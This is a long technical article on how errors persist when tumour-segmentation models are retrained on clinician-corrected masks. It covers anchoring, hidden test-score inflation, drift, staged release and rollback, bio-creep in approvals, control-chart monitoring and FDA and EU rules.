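The level depends strongly on where the labels come from. Masks that pass uninspected keep all of the error, so if 40% of masks pass this way, *s* becomes 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82. Independent masks contain none of it, so if they make up 20% of the labels, *s* becomes 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56.

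| Training labels | *s* | Level when *b* = 0.5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| All masks reviewed | 0.70 | 1.7 mm |
| 40% pass uninspected | 0.82 | 2.8 mm |
| 20% independent, the rest reviewed | 0.56 | 1.1 mm |
| 20% independent, 40% of the rest uninspected | 0.66 | 1.5 mm |

How well reviewers correct matters as much as the mix of labels. If everyone corrected like the best physician in the bladder experiment, who left 43% of the error, the error would settle at 0.9 mm. If everyone corrected like the worst, who left 103%, it would keep growing, from 5 mm to 5.7 and then 6.3 mm, although someone would presumably notice before long.

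### What the illustration assumes

The most important assumption is that each new model reproduces its labels exactly, apart from *b*. Real networks don't, so the actual error can be larger or smaller than calculated here. The figure of 0.70 also comes from a single round of review, and nobody retrained a model on those contours. The numbers illustrate how the loop works and are not a forecast for any department.

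The equation also uses the same *s* for large and small errors. The bladder experiment supports this, since physicians left a similar share of small and large differences uncorrected. But the result changes if a department tells reviewers to accept any error below 2 mm. Small errors then enter the labels uncorrected, and each round adds another 0.5 mm until the error exceeds 2 mm and reviewers start correcting it. If *s* stays the same above that limit, the error eventually moves between about 1.9 and 2.5 mm. A tolerance that is safe for the patient can therefore limit how accurate later models become.

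Some of the new bias may come from the reviewers' own habits. Suppose reviewers working alone would draw the edge 2 mm too far out, and they give the model's contour a weight of 0.7 when correcting it. The error in each reviewed mask is then 0.7 times the model's error, plus 0.6 mm (0.3 × 2 mm). If training adds no further error, the model's error settles at 0.6/0.3 = 2 mm. For any weight below 1, the model ends up with the reviewers' own bias, and anchoring only determines how long this takes. Guberina and colleagues found no significant constant offset in their physicians' corrections, so any shared bias of this kind was probably small in that experiment.

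Finally, the equation assumes that the developer trains each model only on the latest masks. If the developer pools equal batches from every round, the old errors stay in the training data. After two rounds with no new bias, the 5 mm error falls only to 3.0 mm, compared with 2.45 mm with training on the latest masks alone.

### When the bias stays bounded

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed a similar cycle mathematically. They had in mind photo-tagging software whose tags end up on the internet, where developers collect them to train the next version. Their procedure works as follows:

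1. Train the first model on examples that people have labelled.
2. Add *m* new examples with human labels and *k* new examples with the current model's labels, which nobody corrects.
3. Retrain the model from scratch on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

They track a bias such as the difference between the share of images that the model labels "dog" and the true share. The bias stays bounded if training meets a condition they call consistent calibration. Whatever labels the training data contain, the bias of the trained model's output must on average stay within some amount *δ* of the bias in those data. This *δ* must also not grow as the dataset grows. The model's bias then never exceeds

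$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds follow. If people supply half of the new labels, the limit is 2*δ*. If they supply a fifth, it is 5*δ*, and if they supply none, there is no finite limit.

The equation for contour errors leads to the same formula. An uncorrected model label keeps all its bias, so *s* is the model's share of the new labels, *k*/(*m* + *k*), and *δ* replaces *b*. Dividing *δ* by 1 − *s* gives the limit above. Clinical review limits the error further because reviewers remove part of it from the model's labels. With 0.5 mm of new bias per round and 20% independent masks, the error settles at 2.5 mm if nobody corrects the other masks and at 1.1 mm if reviewers remove 30% of their error.

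Independent masks work this well only if they are right on average. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024), Xie and Zhang extend the procedure to human labels with a systematic bias. They mainly study people who change their behaviour to satisfy a model, such as college applicants. That doesn't apply to tumours, but biased human labels are a realistic concern. If the independent masks in the last example are 1 mm too large, they add 0.2 mm per round and the level rises from 1.1 to 1.6 mm.

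### How a threshold can amplify an error

Taori and Hashimoto use a set of photographs of women in healthcare to show how calibration can fail. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which are which. A model that always chooses the more probable label calls everyone a nurse, so the share labelled as nurses rises in the next dataset. A model that chose labels at random in the original proportions would keep that share at two-thirds.

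Segmentation models usually work like the first of these, because a threshold turns each voxel's probability into a yes or no. Suppose a model leaves out the faint margin of a certain kind of tumour, and reviewers add it back in 40% of the masks. A network trained with cross-entropy would output about 0.4 for those voxels, and a threshold of 0.5 would leave the margin out of every new mask. If reviewers keep adding it back at the same rate, the margin stays missing through any number of retrainings. If they add it back in 60% of the masks, the next model includes it every time. A modest difference in review quality can therefore determine whether an error persists, which the equation in millimetres doesn't capture.

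Taori and Hashimoto tested their analysis in three experiments. In the first, half of the images showed dogs, and the dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds. The share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Overall accuracy improved even as this bias grew, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the models had more data.

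The second experiment was much less stable. It used photographs of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model predicted "female" for about 90% of them. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and to 95% when it labelled half. Because the initial error was 20 points, even the limit of 2*δ* allows a bias of 40 points, which is more than the 30 points between 70% and 100%.

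In the third experiment, a small language model completed sentences, and its own completions made up 80% of each new batch. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the software sampled words at random from the model's probabilities. It rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when the software searched for the most probable text, which was above the formula's limit. This fits the explanation that always choosing the most probable answer makes the loop less stable. However, a clinic that needs one contour can't simply switch to random sampling.

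All three experiments are simulations in which nobody corrected the model's labels, so they show more directly what happens to accepted masks than to corrected ones.

### Errors that become labels in hospital records

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described feedback loops as a risk that nobody had yet observed in healthcare. Much of the later work has relied on simulation. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die within 48 hours. If the model wrongly predicts death, clinicians may switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The hospital's records then make the prediction look right, and the next model learns from those records.

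The simulation used about 31,000 records from a Boston hospital. Adam and colleagues trained the first model on data from 1996 to 1998 and updated it every year until 2019. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death. The models deteriorated over time, and several factors affected how fast:

- **False alarms.** Choosing the alarm threshold that gave the best initial F1 score, a measure that balances missed deaths against false alarms, produced false alarms for 19% of survivors. A stricter threshold with a rate of 9% gave better results on average after 2002.
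- **Size of the network.** At a false alarm rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a simple logistic regression, because it fitted the wrong labels more closely. Standard methods of limiting overfitting slowed the decline.
- **Old data.** Frequent updates did more harm when the developer discarded older records. When the developer kept the original training data, the frequency of updates made no significant difference.

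Segmentation networks are far larger than the ones in this study, so they may also fit wrong labels closely. But Adam and colleagues worked with tables of patient measurements, so their results may not hold for images.

Encouragingly for clinical review, a model with a 20% false alarm rate, half of whose false alarms were corrected at random, deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate and no corrections, although both started with about the same number of wrong labels. The random corrections included some high-confidence mistakes, while a stricter threshold removes only borderline ones. Reviewers of tumour masks would gain the same advantage only if they also caught the model's high-confidence errors.

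Software was a poor substitute for such a reviewer. Adam and colleagues tested three methods of finding wrong labels, including one that discards cases on which the model is unsure. In data on people's incomes, the methods were worse at finding labels corrupted by the model's own errors than labels corrupted at random. In data on credit risk, none found the model's errors better than chance. A developer therefore can't rely on software to clean a pool of reviewed masks.

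Errors in tumour masks are easier to check than errors in these hospital records, because a wrong contour doesn't change the tumour on the stored scan. Another clinician can outline the tumour years later without seeing the model's mask, whereas nobody can find out whether a patient who died in palliative care would have survived with treatment.

The closest evidence from a model in clinical use concerns labels corrupted by the model's successes, rather than by its mistakes as in tumour masks. CHARTwatch, which a Toronto hospital introduced in 2020, warns staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. If staff respond and prevent the deterioration, a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied 100 consecutive alerts and used the results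 to choose realistic values for simulated retraining. Contamination reduced the AUC, a measure of how well the model separates patients who deteriorate from those who don't, by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the losses added up. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) examines the same problem mathematically.

### Retraining segmentation models on their own masks

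*SemiSAM-O1* (2026) shows errors passing from one segmentation model to the next through the labels alone. The experiment started with 75 MRI scans of the heart's left atrium, only one of which had a human mask. Software made rough masks for the others by looking for similar image features. The software then trained a network on these masks, used it to make new ones, and repeated the process for eight rounds.

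The masks on the training scans had a Dice score of 0.47 against human masks at the start, 0.74 after one round and 0.77 after two, and the score then stayed at about that level. On separate test scans, the best network from the first three rounds scored 0.77, while a network trained on human masks for all the training scans scored 0.88.

The developers retrained the network from scratch in every round, so its parameters couldn't carry errors over from the previous round. *SemiSAM-O1* attributes the plateau to systematic errors that remained in the masks. If this is right, retraining from scratch may prevent some problems of fine-tuning, but it doesn't stop the network from relearning errors from the masks. The limited information in a single human mask could also explain part of the plateau.

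The software replaced the most uncertain 10% of masks in each round with a weighted vote among the masks of five similar scans, and no clinician reviewed the masks. When the researchers removed this replacement step, the improvement from round to round disappeared. The software left masks unchanged where the network was confident, even if they were wrong. *iSAGE* (2026), which retrains models for aerial and satellite images, relies on a person because a model's confident errors look just like its confident correct answers.

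Repeated retraining doesn't have to stall this early if each round adds correct information from outside the model. In Zhang's "better or worse" test, a program supplied this information from the reference masks, and accuracy kept rising. Clinicians who give the model's contour a weight of 0.7 supply much less of it.

*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews several small projects in which human corrections have also produced useful models. With Cellpose 2.0, a tool for outlining cells in microscope images, one person corrected the masks on each image and retrained the model before moving to the next. After 100 to 200 hand-drawn cells, the model agreed with this person almost as well as the person agreed with themselves. Cells often have clearer edges than tumours, and a test based on one annotator's masks can't reveal that annotator's bias. Sporring warns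 that better correction of the current image doesn't show that the model will do better on later ones.

No published study appears to have shown the full loop in a deployed segmentation product. This is only weak evidence that the loop is harmless, because few products learn from routine corrections and hospitals seldom collect the independent masks needed to detect it. Researchers have measured partial correction by physicians and the survival of errors through retraining, but only in separate experiments. They could study both together by training a model to draw tumours 5 mm too large, having clinicians correct its masks, retraining it on the result, and repeating the correction and retraining three times. Comparing the model's masks with independent masks of the same tumours would show how much of the 5 mm remained after each round.

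### Why test scores can hide the loop

If a developer tests a new model on reviewed masks, the test data contain the same errors as the training data. Suppose the old model outlines a tumour of 20 mm radius perfectly. Reviewers who would by themselves draw the radius 2 mm too large give the model's contour a weight of 0.7 and their own a weight of 0.3, so the radius of the reviewed mask is 0.6 mm too large. A new model trained on such masks then reproduces them exactly.

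| Dice score measured against | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed masks kept out of training | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| The true tumour | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The new model scores higher on the test although it is worse. Keeping the test patients separate from the training patients doesn't prevent this, because the old model produced both sets of masks and the same reviewers checked them.

The score can also rise without any retraining. Suppose a model draws the same tumour 2 mm too small, so its true Dice score is 0.84. At first, reviewers remove half of the error, and the model scores 0.92 against their masks. A year later they trust the model more and remove only a tenth, so it scores 0.98 even though it hasn't changed. Adam and colleagues give the same warning about hospital records, where errors that enter the labels can make a deteriorating model seem to improve.

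Measuring corrections has the same weakness. In the earlier illustration, the error stops changing when reviewers remove as much as each round adds, which means moving the contour by an average of 0.5 mm. This average is the same whether 40% of masks pass uninspected or none do, but the true error is 2.8 mm in the first case and 1.7 mm in the second. A department that looked only at the size of corrections could not distinguish the two cases.

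Independent masks reveal the error, but a Dice score doesn't show its direction, so the developer should also measure whether the model's contour lies inside or outside the independent one. If clinicians' independent contours vary by 2 mm around the true edge, the average over 25 tumours is uncertain by about 0.4 mm, which is precise enough to detect a systematic error of 1.7 mm.

### Telling the loop apart from drift

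A model's accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to its own output. *Deep learning for autosegmentation for radiotherapy treatment planning* lists differences in imaging protocols, patient anatomy and tumour characteristics among the obstacles to using a model in a new setting. The same differences can arise over time within one hospital. Contouring guidelines can also change, making previously correct masks wrong.

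| Cause | What changes | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or protocol | the images | the same model does worse against independent masks on new scans than on old ones |
| Different patients | the mix of tumours | average accuracy changes, but accuracy on each kind of tumour doesn't |
| New contouring guideline | the correct mask | clinicians outline the same old scan differently under the new rules |
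| Feedback loop | the labels | reviewed masks differ from independent ones in the direction of the model's error, and the next model repeats that error |

Several causes can act at once, and a retrained model may also have forgotten older cases. Adam and colleagues note that methods for detecting a change in the overall proportion of labels don't identify which labels are wrong. A warning from such a method is therefore only a reason to compare reviewed masks with independent ones. There is still little evidence on drift in clinical segmentation, and the protocol for a systematic review, *Segmentation for pelvic malignancies in radiation oncology practice*, includes drift among the data to collect.

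Drift and the loop can also make each other worse. If a new scanner adds 3 mm to the model's error, retraining on the new scans removes that error only gradually when reviewers leave 70% of it in the labels. In that case, 2.1 mm of the added error remains after the first retraining and about 1.5 mm after the second.

A new guideline creates a similar delay. Suppose it tells clinicians to draw the target 5 mm further out. Reviewers who start from the old model's contour and move it only 30% of the way produce masks that are 3.5 mm short of the new standard. If they correct each new model's contours by the same proportion, the model is still 1.7 mm short after three rounds of retraining. The department could avoid most of this delay by having clinicians outline a batch of tumours under the new guideline without seeing the model's masks, and training the next model on those outlines.

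## Testing, releasing and monitoring an updated model

A retrained model can fix one error and introduce another, and reviewers will start from its contours as soon as the hospital installs it. A department therefore needs evidence about the new model before patients depend on it, and a way of returning to the old one. A careful release could follow these steps:

1. Freeze the new model, and choose the measures and pass marks before anyone sees a test result.
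2. Run the old and new models on the same locked test set, which contains only independent masks of patients whose scans never entered training.
3. Compare the results separately by tumour size, site and scanner.
4. Run the new model silently on current patients while clinicians keep using the old one.
5. Release it to a small part of the department, then to the rest.
6. Monitor it, and go back to the old version if it falls short of the agreed limits.

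### Comparing the new model with the old one

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a head-to-head comparison on sealed cases, with assessors who don't know which system produced which result. The masks in the test set have to be independent of the old model, because a reviewed mask may still contain that model's errors.

Testing both models on the same patients makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the new model's Dice score minus the old model's varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 patients, the average difference is uncertain by about ±0.01. If the department has decided to accept a loss of up to 0.02, the new model passes when the whole range lies above −0.02. With only ten patients, the uncertainty is about ±0.04, so a test on ten small tumours could easily miss a loss of 0.03.

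The overall average can also hide a loss in one group, as in this invented result:

| Tumours | Patients | Old model's Dice | New model's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm or larger | 80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Smaller than 3 cm | 20 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| All | 100 | 0.852 | 0.856 |

An updated model can score higher overall than the old one even if it has become much worse on small tumours. Zhu recommends breaking results down by site, scanner, target size, pathology and difficulty, and reporting the worst group and the lowest-scoring cases as well as the average. Missed tumours need a separate count, since missing one tumour completely lowers the average score over 100 tumours by less than 0.01.

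*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that a sealed test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases doesn't by itself prevent this. Suppose a developer tests ten candidate models that are all equally good, and chance moves each one's average score up or down by about 0.01. The highest of the ten scores will then be about 0.015 above that model's true level. A developer can avoid relying on this inflated score by choosing between candidates on one test set and opening a second, sealed set only for the winner. If the winner fails and the developer uses the failures to repair it, the next candidate needs new sealed cases.

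### Running the new model silently

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform on which every model goes through a silent run before clinicians see its output. Each version needs a label listing its intended use, accuracy by subgroup, known failures and last validation date. The platform logs the inputs, outputs and model version every time a model runs.

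A silent run can expose problems that stored test cases don't contain, such as a scanner protocol introduced last month or an image series that arrives incomplete. According to Zhu, it can also show how many cases arrive, how often they differ from the training data and how much work the system might create, but it can't measure anchoring or time saved because clinicians don't see the masks.

Scoring both models against the reviewed masks that the department collects for every patient during the run favours the old model, because reviewers started from its contours. Suppose the old model draws an edge 5 mm too far out, reviewers leave 70% of the error, and the new model draws the edge exactly right. The reviewed edge is then 3.5 mm too far out. Measured against it, the old model appears to be off by 1.5 mm and the new one by 3.5 mm, so the department would turn down the better model.

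Comparing the two models' masks with each other is still useful for finding patients on whom they disagree strongly. A clinician who has seen neither mask can then outline those tumours. The department should also have someone outline a random sample of cases, because those with the largest disagreements aren't typical.

### Release and rollback

According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, the evidence required for a change should depend on how much harm it could do, how many patients it reaches and how quickly someone can reverse it. A narrow, low-risk change may need only a blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored release, but a broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse needs a prospective study in the workflow where clinicians will use the model. Retraining can alter a network's contours on any tumour, so a department shouldn't treat an update as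 narrow just because the developer added only a few training cases.

Updating the model while a patient is being treated can distort the measured change in tumour size. If the old model always left out part of a tumour and the updated one includes it, the tumour will seem to have shrunk less than it has, as in the earlier example of correcting only one of two masks. The department can avoid this by also running the updated model on the earlier scan and comparing the two new masks.

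A hospital can roll back an update only if it has kept the old model, its settings and its supporting software in working order. The limits that trigger a rollback should be set before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the new version. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* adds that poor clinical performance should trigger a rollback even if automated scores have improved. After a rollback, the department has to find the masks that the withdrawn version produced. If its records include the model version, the department can recheck those patients and keep their masks out of the next training set until someone has examined them.

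### How small losses add up

A series of updates can leave the model worse than the original, even if every update passes its test. Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new treatment only has to be "not much worse" than the last approved one.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated repeated updates to diagnostic software that gives a yes-or-no answer. They tracked its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing updates that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating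 which measure got worse. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

| Approval rule | Average number of updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 8.9 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Compare with the first version | 1.2 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
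| Compare with every approved version | 1.0 | 0.778 | 0.781 |

Comparing only with the first version worked here, but it fails when a model has improved since its first release. In a second simulation, the proposed updates got better for a while and then alternated between decline and improvement. Under the first-version rule, the software lost most of its gains and ended with a sensitivity of 0.749, compared with 0.799 under the rule that used every approved version.

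That stricter rule also limits the chance of error across repeated tests, so good updates take longer to pass. When every proposed update was a real improvement, the software's average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 0.753 with the stricter rule and 0.771 with the rule that compared updates only with the last version.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the protection also depends on the data following the same distribution throughout. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues in which the ranking of the versions kept changing, the strict rule approved updates that happened to look good at the time. The software ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 without any updates.

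Small losses can also add up over successive updates to a segmentation model. Suppose a department accepts any update whose average contour error is at most 0.5 mm larger than its predecessor's. Four successive versions with errors of 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2 mm would all pass, although the last is 1.2 mm worse than the first. Comparing each version with the best earlier one would have stopped the third. A percentage margin has the same weakness. *Robust by Design* (2026) accepts a retrained image classifier if its accuracy, sensitivity and other measures fall by no more than 5% on an unchanged test set. If a developer compared each version only with the one before it, five updates could reduce a sensitivity of 0.90 to about 0.70.

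A department that keeps its old model versions can run all of them on the current test set, which takes only computing time. The test scans need to be current because the best version may change when the scanner does.

### Zhu's proposals for reversible updates

Some software could adapt much faster than this, while a reviewer is still working on a patient's case. Zhu's 2026 proposals, still untested, are meant to make such changes reversible. When the reviewer corrects part of a mask, the software may adjust the model for that case, and a separate monitor checks the adjusted model. If it fails, the software restores the earlier state and either shows the reviewer a different question or sends the case for full review.

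Zhu wants the monitor to be frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed, its developers calibrate it on data not used in the adaptation, and it never learns from the clinician's response that triggered the update. The model it checks can still learn from that response. If a tired reviewer erases a piece of real tumour and the model adapts by leaving such pieces out, a monitor that had learned from the same erasure might approve the change, but a frozen one might still catch it.

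The proposal also penalises updates that harm what the model could already do. Let *L*(*f*) be the loss of model *f* on a fixed set of reference cases, *f*₀ the model before the first adjustment, and *ε* the loss that the developer is willing to tolerate. The penalty is

$$P=\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;L(f)-L(f_0)-\varepsilon\bigr)$$

where *λ* sets how heavily it counts. If the original loss is 0.10 and *ε* is 0.02, an update with a loss of 0.11 costs nothing, while one with a loss of 0.15 costs 0.03*λ*. Because the comparison is always with *f*₀, several small adjustments can't each use up the full tolerance. If the software kept its changes from one patient to the next and reset *f*₀ every time, bio-creep could return. Zhu avoids this by discarding the adjustments at the end of each case.

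The system would apply what it learned to later patients more slowly, through periodic, audited updates. It would share a correction pattern with everyone only if several readers had produced it independently in similar cases. A pattern from one reader would affect only that reader's results, and the system would discard a correction that occurred only once. This could keep one reader's habits from affecting other readers' results. It wouldn't help with an error that no reader corrects, because the system would have no correction to store.

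Zhu also asks developers to report how often the monitor reverses an update. A count of zero could mean that every update was good or that the monitor never reacts.

### What a fall in editing can mean

After release, the easiest thing to track is how much reviewers edit. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, tracked this for 18 months at a London hospital trust, where about 40 staff used a commercial model to outline healthy organs, not tumours. For 1,255 patients, a script compared the model's contours with the versions staff finally approved. It counted the unchanged contours and calculated the surface Dice score, which here measures how much of the two contours lies within 3 mm of each other.

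Editing fell after roughly the first two months and then levelled off. The share of contours that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to about 40%, and the average surface Dice score rose from 0.87 to 0.97. Some of this change occurred because the hospital had changed how it outlined certain organs and the developer had updated the model. Mason and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the three affected structures. The unedited share still rose, from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%, but the surface Dice score stayed about the same.

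An edit of less than 3 mm changes the unedited share but not the surface Dice score, so the edits that disappeared were probably mostly small. Staff seem to have kept correcting the larger errors they had corrected before. The audit can't show how many larger errors staff missed from the start.

| Possible explanation | Example from the audit | How a department could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Local practice changed | staff began to include the neck of the thigh bone, as the model already did | have clinicians outline old scans by hand under the current rules |
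| The model or its settings changed | the hospital set the software to enlarge the spinal cord by 1 mm, and an update improved the heart contour | run the earlier version on the new scans |
| Staff ignored harmless errors | they stopped editing the spinal canal far from the treated area | recalculate the dose with independent masks |
| Staff became complacent | editing of the large airways fell, though there were only 27 such contours | see whether approved contours differ from independent ones in the direction of the model's error |

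The mix of patients also changed from the seventh month, when the hospital began outlining simple prostate cases with other software. This removed them from the audit, but too late to explain the first drop. Staff said they had adopted a more standard way of outlining and had stopped making edits that didn't affect the treatment plan. Mason and colleagues think the remaining change was probably a mixture of deliberate choice and automation bias. They compared the model only with contours that staff had approved after seeing its output, so their data can't separate the two.

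The share of contours left unedited is hard to interpret without the size of the edits. Staff changed 85% of bladder contours, but the average surface Dice score was 0.98, so most of these edits were tiny. Unusual cases were often more useful to examine than averages. In one two-month period, the model outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of 11 patients, and the hospital reported the fault to the developer. An audit of tumour masks would probably find more frequent and larger edits, since tumours vary more in shape than healthy organs.

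In a guideline from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, Chupetlovska and colleagues recommend recording adjustment time alongside the Dice score. They warn that if the same model's Dice score rises over time while adjustment time falls, automation bias may be the cause. This pattern is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove automation bias, because it would also appear if a new scanner produced clearer images or the hospital sent simpler cases to the model.

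Comparison with independent masks can separate these explanations. Suppose the model's score against reviewed masks has risen from 0.90 to 0.96. If its score against independent masks has also risen, the cases have probably become easier. If its score against independent masks has stayed at 0.85 while the reviewed masks' score against them has dropped from 0.93 to 0.87, reviewers are leaving more errors in place.

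### A control chart for rejections

Deciding by eye whether a month's figures are unusual leads to both false alarms and missed problems. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring methods with known error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release.

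A control chart is a simple method of this kind. The department plots the share of masks that reviewers reject each month and sets limits at three standard deviations from the usual rate. If the usual rate is *p* and reviewers see *n* masks a month, the upper limit is

$$p+3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=0.05+3\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{200}}\approx0.096$$

for a 5% rejection rate and 200 masks. The chart gives an alarm when rejections exceed 9.6%, which means 20 or more in a month. If nothing has changed, this happens by chance in about 0.3% of months, or roughly once in 30 years.

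Because the chart gives so few false alarms, it reacts slowly to moderate changes. If the true rejection rate doubles to 10%, each month has a 53% chance of an alarm, so the department will probably notice within two or three months. If the rate rises only to 7%, the monthly chance is about 7%, and the first alarm would take more than a year on average. A department could detect smaller changes sooner by also adding up the excess rejections over several months.

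An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a problem, and someone has to be responsible for finding out what went wrong. At the congress session on rejected AI findings that Carey reported on, Sergey Morozov recommended a governance committee with the power to withdraw a model. He also mentioned systems that could start retraining automatically when monitoring detects a problem. Automatic retraining would be risky for tumour masks, because the new training data would come from the period when something had gone wrong.

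The chart's main weakness is that it tracks reviewers' actions rather than the quality of the masks. Suppose 10 of the 200 masks are bad in a normal month and reviewers reject all of them. After a change of scanner, 30 are bad, but reviewers have come to trust the model and reject only 10 of them.

| | Bad masks | Rejected | Rejection rate | Bad masks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 10 | 10 | 5% | 0 |
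| After the change | 30 | 10 | 5% | 20 |

The chart shows a flat line while 20 bad masks a month reach patients' records. A lower limit hardly helps, because it lies at 0.4% and would trigger an alarm only in a month when reviewers rejected no masks. Even if complacency cut the rejection rate from 5% to 2%, the chance of such a month would be less than 2%.

### Monthly samples of independent masks

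To fill this gap, a department can pick 20 accepted masks at random each month and ask a clinician to outline the same tumours without seeing the model's contour or the reviewed one. At 20 minutes per tumour, this takes about 6 hours and 40 minutes. In the example above, 20 of the 190 accepted masks are bad, so a sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

Clinicians' independent masks also differ from each other, so the department needs to know how much they usually differ. If the reviewed and independent masks differ by more than that, the department can ask a third person to look at the case.

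A second control chart can use the samples to plot how far reviewed contours lie outside or inside the independent ones on average. If this distance varies between tumours with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the average of 20 tumours has a standard deviation of 0.45 mm, and the limits lie about 1.3 mm either side of the usual value. A shift of 3.5 mm would cause an alarm at once. A shift of 1 mm would cause one in only about one month in five, so pooling several months as well is worthwhile.

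An average over all tumours can hide an error that affects only a few, such as those next to a blood vessel. After an update, the department could sample extra cases from the groups where the old and new models differ most. It should also randomly assign each new independent mask to training or a future test set before anyone compares the masks. Using the same patient for both would make the next test too easy.

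### Fixed versions, and the rules for changing them

A department can test and roll back a model in this way only if the model stays the same between releases. The little published evidence about individual products suggests that it does. The software that Mason and colleagues audited went from version 1.2.3 to 1.2.5 during the 18 months. Its heart contour improved because the developer issued an update after feedback from the hospital, not because the software learned from each correction. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the FDA had historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval.

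US rules now allow a manufacturer to get approval for changes to a device in advance. The FDA's latest guidance on this is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. The guidance also sets out which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

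The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), since replaced by a 2025 version, advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes in the plan and to link each one to a test. A manufacturer that makes a planned change without following the agreed methods will probably need to submit a new application. The agency is willing to consider updates that software installs automatically, and suggests that manufacturers define clear boundaries for them. Manufacturers should state in the labelling that updates may alter the device's performance, and explain how they will tell users about each change.

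The FDA says it doesn't intend to review again whether changes made under an authorised plan were adequate, so the plan has to specify a sound test from the start. If it allows a manufacturer to score updates against reviewed masks, every later version could pass while inheriting the same error from those masks.

One rule in the 2024 edition offers some protection against bio-creep. Many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under its plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA cleared before those changes. This protection ends once the FDA clears the changed version in a later application, because manufacturers can then use that version for the comparison. The guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers must still follow the laws it is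 based on.

The European Union's AI Act deals with two of the problems in reviewing masks. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale.

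Article 15's wording about continued learning fits software that changes during use. It is less clear that the wording covers a product released in fixed versions, even if the developer retrains each version on reviewer-corrected masks from the previous one. The feedback loop is the same in both cases but slower with fixed versions. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices, those duties now begin on 2 August 2028.
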